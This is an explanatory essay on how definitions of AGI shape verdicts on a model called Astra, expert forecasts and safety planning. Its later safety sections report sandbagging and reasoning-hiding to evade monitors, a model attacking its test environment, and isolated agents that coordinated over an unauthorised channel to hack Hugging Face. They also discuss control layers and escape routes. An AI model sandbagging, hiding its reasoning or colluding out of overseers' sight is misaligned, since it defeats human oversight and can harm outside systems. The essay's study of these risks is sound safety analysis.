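AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compares Astra's published results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed, including the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would treat success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

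AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the arrival claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Counting the proof as Astra's own would repeat the mistake of treating a bundle of tools as one general system.

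According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, AGI Society concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet justify saying that Astra has reached AGI. The society distinguishes abilities that Astra lacks from abilities that nobody has tested, so it has not concluded that Astra falls short.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, says that general intelligence can be defined. Its analysts judge Astra by its learning, collaboration and tool-building, and classify it as an early form of competent AGI that still needs close supervision. They admit that its learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable. The same observations would count against Astra under a definition that required lasting learning or dependable work with others.

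Huxiu suggests more simply that the disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, because its arrival would end the dispute. But people who use different definitions could keep disagreeing however capable the systems became. The argument works only if AGI means a system that satisfies every definition.

### Yes, no or no verdict

Aguilera Briones examines a typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim can be true if AGI only requires outperforming the adult on a sufficiently broad selection of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require a match across all ten domains, and GPT-5 falls short because it lacks long-term memory. The claim sounds convincing partly because it uses the well-educated adult from this stricter definition but applies the easier test.

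Aguilera Briones rates the main types of definition as high, partial or low on five qualities, including how testable they are and how clearly they state the human standard. The definition based on many cognitive tasks, which most readily supports a yes verdict, rates partial on testability and low on the other four. Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions get the best ratings. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether independent raters would agree. His verdicts use evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover Astra.

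The table below combines his verdicts with the later judgements of Astra.

| Standard | Systems judged | Verdict | Social element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming an educated adult at many tasks, Aguilera Briones | Models of 2024–2025 | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough | None required |
| OpenAI's charter, Aguilera Briones | Models of 2024–2025 | No verdict without evidence that AI can replace workers | Only as part of paid work |
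| Levels of AGI | Chatbots of 2023 | No, only "Emerging" | No fixed list of social tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 | No, 57% | Theory of mind, 2 points in 100 |
| Chollet's definition, Aguilera Briones | Entries in the 2025 ARC competition | No | None |
| ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize | Astra | No claim of AGI | None |
| Learning, collaboration and tool-building, Forrester | Astra | Yes, barely competent | Collaboration, judged unreliable |
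| Comparison of proposed tests, AGI Society | Astra | Not yet shown | Turing test, with evidence only from earlier GPT models |

Several of the negative verdicts are old. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, and Astra has since done far better on a newer version of the benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues haven't published a score for Astra.

The charter's definition is hard to apply even with recent results. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one for automating longer workflows. These scores suggest useful progress towards working without supervision, but the definition depends on how many jobs Astra could do better than people, which the scores don't show.

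Social competence had almost no part in the September claims. AGI Society's overview of Astra's evaluations covers reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but not persuasion, negotiation or theory of mind. Other models have done well in tests of persuasion, so Astra might too. Forrester's unfavourable judgement about collaboration comes closest to an assessment of social competence.

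Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved requests for leave without question, and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened before Astra's release, so its losses are not evidence about that model. But a system could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game and still approve every request for leave.

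## How the definition changes forecasts

Two people can agree about everything AI can do now and still forecast human-level AI for dates decades apart, because one defines it as solving unfamiliar games and the other as running a shop. Published forecasts don't show how large this effect is, since people who choose different definitions also tend to disagree about AI itself. A better test is to ask people from the same pool about different definitions, as AI Impacts does in its surveys of AI researchers.

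### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Some forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be achieved, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast full automation of labour, meaning that people could build machines to do the same in every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

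*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that respondents expected full automation 69 years later than HLMI. Full automation shouldn't come later, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task, as HLMI requires, should be able to do every occupation. The table shows when the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance of each.

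| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The December 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. AI Impacts surveyed the 1,580 researchers before GPT-5 existed but published the results only in September 2026. The survey probably under-represents the leading AI companies, whose researchers now publish less at these venues. The gap is narrowing, but AI Impacts still can't fully explain it.

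Respondents answered in one of two formats. Half gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI or full automation would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The format itself had a large effect. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

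AI Impacts used both question formats for both definitions, so the format can't explain the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Curve-fitting can't explain it either, because the gap also appears in the raw answers, which *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined. Among respondents who gave years, the median forecast for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

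Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This difference can't explain much, because respondents would have to consider disruption almost certain for it to reduce 30% to 2%. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Some may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to. If only some did, that would help explain why opinion on full automation was so polarised. By Adamczewski's calculations, one large group considered full automation by 2100 very unlikely and another considered it nearly certain.

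The order of the questions may matter too. The full automation group first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they gave a date for every occupation. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49, so the hard case often wasn't a particularly social job. Retail sales, which mostly involves dealing with people, seemed much easier to automate. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could do it by 2043 was 50%.

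Adamczewski treats the two questions as attempts to date the same event. Pooling the answers gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling is reasonable for definitions this close, but it wouldn't be for most definitions of AGI, which Aguilera Briones argues measure different quantities. Adamczewski also finds that the HLMI date has received far more publicity than the full automation date, so researchers seem to expect the event decades sooner than the pooled figure suggests.

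### What the jury exception removes

HLMI seems to include all social work, but the instruction to ignore the advantages of being human, such as being accepted on a jury, excludes some of it. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror, but a jury is supposed to consist of citizens.

Marriage counselling is harder to classify. Respondents should ignore the advantage a human counsellor has when a couple refuse to talk to a machine. But they should count it against the machine if it fails to detect that the husband is hiding something, because that is a lack of skill. On this strict reading, the exception covers only whether people accept a machine in the role, and HLMI would still have to negotiate, teach and comfort better than human workers do.

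A looser reading excludes all work for which customers prefer a person, which could include much of teaching, nursing, therapy and sales. AI Impacts argues that if a few customers insist on human waiters, their preference would make little difference, so it shouldn't stop a machine from counting as human-level. This argument is much less convincing if most patients insist on human nurses.

The survey doesn't record how respondents read the exception. The exception applied to both questions, so it can't explain the gap between the answers unless people read it differently in each. But anyone who expects machines to learn to write software long before they learn to calm a frightened patient would give a much later date on the strict reading.

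### Metaculus's lists of tests

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, replaces phrases like "every task" with lists of tests. One of its questions, now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), earlier had the bolder title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* Seven months after that question opened, Metaculus added a harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The prediction market Manifold copied the harder question's criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

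| Question | Requirement | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Social competence |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret | Tasks, with some understanding of people |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile of students in the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Tasks |
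| Weakly general | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Learning |
| First general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which judges try to unmask the machine | Social competence |
| First general | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people | Tasks |
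| First general | Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions in many subjects | Tasks |
| First general | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each | Tasks |

An earlier version of the harder question also required at least 75% in every exam subject. By March 2026, only the average score counted, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A system could therefore pass despite a very low score in one subject.

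Both questions require one unified system, not a bundle of separate programs. The system must be able, for example, to explain its answers to exam questions. A typical college-educated person should find the weakly general tests easy, but the harder tests need only be possible for some people.

The harder question does not directly test learning, although a judge could teach the system something during the Turing test and check later whether it remembered. Neither question includes a month-long project. Both also have a narrow social requirement, since the only person the system has to influence is a judge who is trying to identify it.

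The judge in a Turing test may still be the main obstacle to weakly general AI. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this test is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one in which somebody looks for the system's weaknesses. In the contest's traditional final, each of four judges spent 25 minutes questioning a program and a person, and the silver prize required a program to fool half the judges. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but in five-minute games with students and online workers. The Loebner contest ended after 2019, so a capable system may have to wait for somebody to organise a suitable test, unless its developers credibly state that it meets all the criteria.

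The median forecasts for the two questions have moved as follows, with the July 2026 figures taken from Metaculus's question list at the time.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later even though AI systems improved a great deal. Forecasters may have begun to doubt that anyone would stage the right Turing test. Both dates then moved sharply earlier in the three months that included Astra's release.

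By late October, forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived before 23 September 2026, a date already past. Some had perhaps not updated their forecasts, but a past date can still be right because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judges decide later.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for Metaculus's weaker question, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. No system had been accepted by the end of January 2026.

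A separate Metaculus question may help explain why the harder definition has a later forecast date. In October 2025, the median for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, about three years before the medians for the first general AI system. Forecasters therefore seemed to expect a requirement other than conversation, presumably the model car, to be met last. But only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, and they may have been more optimistic than the 1,700 or so who forecast general AI.

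### The chance of meeting every condition

A system has to pass all of Metaculus's tests, so the forecast date depends on whichever test is passed last. The three-part definition works the same way. Suppose that by some year the chance of human-level learning is 60%, of human-level performance on complex tasks 80%, and of human-level social competence 70%. The chance that one system has all three by then could be between 10% and 60%.

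If learning is missing in 40 of 100 possible futures, the ability to do complex tasks in 20 and social competence in 30, the number of futures with all three depends on how those gaps overlap. If no future lacks more than one element, 90 futures lack something and only 10 have all three. If every future that lacks complex tasks or social competence also lacks learning, only 40 futures lack anything and 60 have all three. If the elements are independent, about 34 have all three (100 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7).

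The chance of achieving all three elements depends on whether they tend to arrive together. If all three need a memory that lasts for months, solving that one problem would help with all of them, and the joint chance would be well above 34%. But if companies put most of their effort into programming at the expense of social skills, success at complex tasks would make social competence less likely, and the joint chance could fall below 34%.

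With the same figures, a definition that required only learning and complex tasks would have a 48% chance of being met if the two were independent. Adding social competence lowers that by 14 percentage points, though the reduction could range from zero to 30 points depending on the correlations. Krakauer's benchmarks can't narrow that range because none of them tested social competence.

People who make a single forecast for the whole definition could easily overlook one of its conditions. This may partly explain why forecasters gave earlier dates for "every task" than for a question that first made them think about surgeons and AI researchers.

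### Every profession or only programming

The Forecasting Research Institute uses one of the stricter definitions of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that was excellent at mathematics but worse than good mediators or therapists at their jobs wouldn't qualify.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from April and May 2026 for a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

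Those dates are easy to misread. Half of an 80% chance is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance only later. The question is also about what the panel will say, which might differ from what a system can do. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an earlier report for this reason. The report had presented the forecast share of panellists who would choose a "rapid" progress scenario as the probability of that scenario.

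Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focus on a much narrower milestone, an "automated coder" that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The work involves long, complex tasks and some learning, but almost no social competence beyond understanding what the researchers want. In 2026 the group expected an automated coder around the end of the decade, based largely on the growth of METR's time horizon.

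The definitions probably account for only a few of the roughly 20 years between these forecasts. AI Futures expects an automated coder to speed up AI research so much that far broader systems follow within a few years, so adopting the institute's definition would probably move its date by only that much. AI Futures has also long expected faster progress than most experts do, and it doesn't make its date conditional on a panel's agreement.

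### Frey and Osborne's social barrier

*The Future of Employment*, an influential 2013 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, assumed that work requiring social skills would be among the last to be automated. Frey and Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over 702 US occupations. They identified three barriers to automation: handling objects in awkward or cluttered places, creativity, and social intelligence. They measured the need for social intelligence using official ratings of how much each job requires social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

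Frey and Osborne judged 70 of the occupations by hand with help from machine-learning researchers, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest. They concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Recreational therapists had the lowest risk. Telemarketers had one of the highest, at 99%, even though their job is to persuade strangers.

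Frey and Osborne supported their claim of a social barrier by noting that no program had convinced the judges in the Loebner contest, even though the judges communicated only by text. Text conversation has since proved the easiest part of that barrier to overcome. Language models have passed short Turing tests, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues they were more persuasive than champion debaters. In a later reappraisal, Frey and Osborne argued that face-to-face contact would keep its value longer than text communication.

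The 47% forecast is harder to judge because Frey and Osborne estimated what computers would be able to do, not how many jobs employers would automate. Growth in US employment since 2013 therefore does not show that they were wrong. Treating social intelligence as a barrier was reasonable at the time, but the category combines abilities that machines have acquired at very different speeds. A forecast based on persuasion by text would now look far too late, while one based on caring for a patient in person might still look sensible.

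### Definitions and the pace of progress

Some people think definitions explain less of the disagreement about dates than beliefs about how fast AI will improve. AI Futures, for example, expects such fast progress that its dates are early under almost any definition. People given the same definition also disagree widely. Among AI Impacts' respondents who gave years for HLMI in 2023, the middle 70% expected it to reach a 50% chance somewhere between 7 and 50 years away. The median for HLMI also fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the definition stayed the same.

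A small survey by the news site Cybernews shows the same spread. In early October 2026, 103 researchers answered it, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. On that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. Just over half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

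Beliefs about progress can't explain all of that disagreement, however. Two people who agree about the rate of progress may still disagree about whether AGI exists today, because they differ on how wide "a wide range" is or who counts as well trained.

The definition affects some forecasts much more than others. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answers for HLMI and full automation were 50 years apart among respondents who gave years, slightly more than the 43-year spread in answers about HLMI. Unexplained effects of question order and wording may account for part of that gap. On Metaculus in late October 2026, the medians for the two questions were about three years apart. The middle half of the forecast for the harder question ran from March 2028 to October 2036, a much wider range than the gap between the medians.

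The pace of progress also affects how much a definition matters. Suppose a stricter definition requires ten more doublings of METR's time horizon than a looser one. If the horizon doubles every four months, the stricter definition is met a little over three years later. If it doubles every seven months, the difference is almost six years. People who expect fast progress can therefore be less careful about definitions, provided AI improves on the extra requirement as the time horizon grows. If the extra requirement is social competence, rapid progress in software might not bring it any sooner.

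## How the definition changes safety planning

A company might promise to guard its AI models much more closely once one of them reaches human level. If its definition of human level requires social competence, and models develop that last, the promise could take effect years after a model has learned to break into banks' computer systems. The definition also affects what the company tests, how long it can rely on the results, whether it tests one system or many working together, and its obligations to partners and governments.

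### General ability as a trigger

Every safety plan needs a trigger, the condition that brings its precautions into force. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. The paper considers a hypothetical system at the "Virtuoso" level of the Levels of AGI framework (the 99th percentile of skilled adults), a level it renames "Exceptional".

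The level of capability that Shah and colleagues assume sets the scope of their research. People can't reliably check the work of a system that outperforms nearly every specialist, so a large part of the plan concerns amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. A plan for a system that only matched the median skilled adult could rely more on ordinary supervision. Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence to future work.

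But the safeguards don't depend on a model reaching the "Exceptional" level. Shah and colleagues say that no single level of ability marks the point where severe risks emerge, because different harms depend on different capabilities. To prevent misuse, DeepMind works out how an attacker could cause severe harm and tests whether a model has the abilities the attack requires. If it does, DeepMind adds safeguards and then tries to break them, even if the model is still poor at most human work.

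### Dangerous abilities without AGI

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for particular capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
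- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

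Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark of known security flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the computer.

Two days before Brockman welcomed the AGI era, OpenAI announced that it would at first limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. That decision did not require anyone to settle whether Astra was AGI. Someone who thinks Astra is far below human level, perhaps because it collaborates unreliably, can still accept that it would be dangerous if a criminal used it.

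Anthropic has two thresholds for how much a model can help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help but had not crossed CB-2. Neither threshold depends on whether the model can run a project or settle a dispute.

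Thresholds for single capabilities also have definitional problems. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many" well-defended systems, and experts could disagree about how many that is. But this disagreement is much narrower than the one about AGI, and a few more tests could often settle it.

A more serious weakness is that these thresholds cover only dangers somebody has thought of. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to misuse works only if DeepMind identifies a risk before it leads to severe harm. A system with broad abilities could combine them in ways nobody planned for. A measure of general ability is therefore still useful for deciding how widely to search for new dangers, even if it shouldn't determine when protection against known dangers begins.

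### Persuasion and deception as hazards

The scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use doesn't test persuasion, so a model could become more persuasive than the world-champion debaters in Hackenburg's experiments without scoring any higher on it.

Even a score that included persuasion could be misleading, because a system's strongest abilities often matter more for safety than its weakest. Rating a system by its lowest score is reasonable for a firm choosing an office assistant, since an assistant that forgets its promises can't do the job. But if a system is at the 99th percentile for deception and the 20th for everything else, the same rule rates it at 20, which is a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

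Burnell and colleagues include deception and persuasion in their proposed profile but mark both as potentially harmful, so a higher rank isn't always better. The simplest way they suggest to score a faculty is to combine the results of all its tasks. A system that deceives well and cooperates badly could then get the same score for social cognition as one that does the opposite, so a safety evaluator would need the separate results for each task.

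METR lists persuasion and manipulation among the severe risks of AGI, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It says systems short of AGI could pose the same risks to a lesser degree. It is unclear how much persuasive AI changes public opinion, partly because getting a message to people may be harder than writing it.

Deception also makes other tests less trustworthy. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought developers could argue that their models were safe because capability tests showed the models could not cause severe harm even if they tried. They warned that this argument might soon stop working for the most capable systems. It also assumes that a model does its best on the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. Astra was also better than its predecessor,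 GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI found this mainly by telling the model to evade the monitors, so it is evidence of Astra's abilities rather than its usual behavior.

### Social competence as a support for safety

A manager tells an AI office assistant to do whatever it takes to find out why a deadline was missed. An assistant with little social competence might read everyone's private messages. One that understands the firm would know that the manager didn't mean this, and that the staff would stop trusting both of them if it did so.

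Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes, in which an AI system doesn't know that its actions will lead to harm the developer didn't intend, from misalignment, in which it does know. If the assistant read the messages without knowing that the staff would object, that would be a mistake, and better social understanding would help prevent it. If it knew they would object and read the messages anyway, that would be misalignment, and social competence would only help it avoid being found out.

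Other benefits come from dealing well with people and machines that have different goals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, proposes a field of research on this and identifies four things that help agents cooperate: understanding one another, communicating, making credible commitments, and having institutions such as shared rules. Suppose two firms' assistants are negotiating a delivery date. If each exaggerates how urgent its deadline is, they may fail to agree even though some date suits both. They could avoid this if each had a way to make its statements believable.

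Cooperation can harm people outside the agreement. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together without exchanging messages. The two assistants could likewise agree on a date that suits both firms but leaves a third without its supplies.

An ability to cooperate also doesn't show that a system will cooperate. Hacking provides the best recent example of how ability and propensity can move in different directions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then used the test's hardest tasks to build a simulated version in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests.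 Astra, a much better hacker, never tried to, and it also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its commands.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and a system that behaves well in one simulation may not in another. The results are still useful because they measure something no capability score includes. A trustworthy mediator and a skilled fraudster could both meet a definition of human-level AI that requires social competence, so a safety plan needs a separate test to tell them apart.

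### Testing a system that keeps learning

A firm tests its assistant in January and finds that it handles expense claims honestly. By June, the assistant has learned the firm's rules from hundreds of corrections, but it may also have learned that the finance director never reads claims under £50. The January result describes the assistant before it learned these things, so it may no longer hold.

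If a definition of human-level AI requires lasting adaptation, the better a system meets it, the sooner the system's test results may go out of date. Burnell and colleagues think a robust system should keep acquiring and retaining knowledge over time, so a profile of its abilities would need to include the test date.

Shah and colleagues considered a severe version of this problem, which they call goal drift. A system that learned enough while in use could change its abilities and tendencies so much that its safety training no longer held. They set the problem aside in 2025, partly because they thought AI would lag far behind people at learning new things on the spot. They mentioned ARC-AGI as a test of this skill, and Astra has since scored far higher than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3.

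Those scores weaken one of the reasons for setting aside the problem of goal drift, and Shah and colleagues themselves asked researchers to keep monitoring this ability to see whether that reason still holds. The scores don't show that Astra's goals drift, because learning a game's rules in one session is very different from changing one's goals.

A product can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI (2026) released its system card for Astra on 3 September. It added results from updated alignment tests on 22 September, then added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Whether the earlier tests cover these agents depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model, most of the old results still apply. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and on that view an agent that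 runs all day is a new system.

A safety plan could require new tests at fixed intervals or whenever the system's tools change. Even if quarterly tests caught every harmful habit, one that developed at a random time would go undetected for about 45 days on average. Continuous monitoring can shorten this delay. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in use and can stop a task automatically, though this protection weakens if models get better at hiding their reasoning.

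### Groups of agents as the unit

Suppose a firm has three AI agents. One learns as well as a person, one handles long projects, and one deals well with people, but each is poor at the other two. Each agent fails the three-part definition when tested alone, but the group might pass if a fourth program sends each piece of work to the right agent.

Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a patchwork AGI. They hypothesise that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, which involves writing a financial report, one agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

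The hypothesis rests partly on cost. A firm won't pay for the most capable model to do a job that a cheap specialist can do well enough, so many specialised agents are likely to coexist. Shared communication standards help them find and hire one another. The group may also include people who do narrow tasks or physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a group as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

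This resembles MIRI's bundle of narrow tools, except that nobody need have designed it. Developers can test a single system before release, but a patchwork might become general gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks, and the change might not be obvious. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Monitors could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

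The first condition alone would be far too easy to meet, since almost any company can do things that no employee can. The breadth of the problems therefore matters most, which raises the question of how much breadth is enough. People disagree about the same question for single systems.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why testers might want to examine groups of agents whether or not the groups count as AGI. A METR investigation published in August 2026 found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Testing one agent alone could not have shown how they would behave together, though the incident isn't evidence of a patchwork AGI.

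Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection:

- Agents trade with one another inside a controlled market, with limited access to the outside world and automatic halts if activity surges.
- Each agent has to meet basic safety standards before it can enter.
- Human overseers and automatic monitors watch the whole network.
- Laws assign liability, require insurance and limit the concentration of computing power.

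In the market, each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and some would have to put down a deposit that they would lose if they caused harm.

Several layers of safeguards help most if they fail for different reasons. Four layers that each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour would together miss only 0.01% if their failures were independent, but the full 10% if they all missed the same behaviour because of a shared weakness.

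Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge some difficult problems with the proposal. A market sealed off from the world is safe but not very useful, and every channel to the outside is a possible escape route. People who have to approve important actions may not keep up with thousands of agents. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful owners could lose business to careless ones. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) likewise warns against certification that penalises those who comply. It also says that verifying each agent does not ensure that the whole system is safe.

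Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because messages and payments are more visible than a model's internal workings. That is plausible, but only if someone is watching all the channels the agents use, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack used one they weren't supposed to have.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a definition of AGI also affected the rights of OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft. Under their agreement, Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI.

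The news site The Information reported that a 2023 contract tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). As with any economic threshold, whether a system met that threshold would have depended on competition as well as on what the system could do.

OpenAI also had an interest in the verdict, so in October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, according to software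 developer Simon Willison's collection of their statements (Willison, 2026).

Two months later they removed the clause. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that the revenue payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel or any formal duty to announce AGI.

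| Terms | How the parties would establish AGI | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, as reported | Systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit | Microsoft could lose some of its rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Revenue sharing ends. Microsoft's rights to research methods also end, if they haven't already expired after 2030 |
| April 2026 | No procedure | Nothing. Capped revenue sharing runs through 2030 and Microsoft's non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

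The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that both companies called the new terms clearer and more predictable. This is easy to believe, because the terms rely on a fixed date, the end of 2030. They also meant that Brockman's statement in September that he thought AGI had arrived did not change either company's rights under the agreement.

### How laws define the models they cover

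Brockman's claim had no automatic legal effect either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the US government review Brockman cited is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

The laws that apply to such models avoid the term AGI. The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers "general-purpose" models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, without using human performance as a standard. It sets stricter duties for models that pose a systemic risk, and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue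 above $500 million.

A developer can calculate how many operations training will take before it starts, so it knows in advance which rules will apply. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose training a model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a better method produces an equally capable model with half as many. At 6 × 10^25, the new model falls outside the California law but is still well above the EU's threshold.

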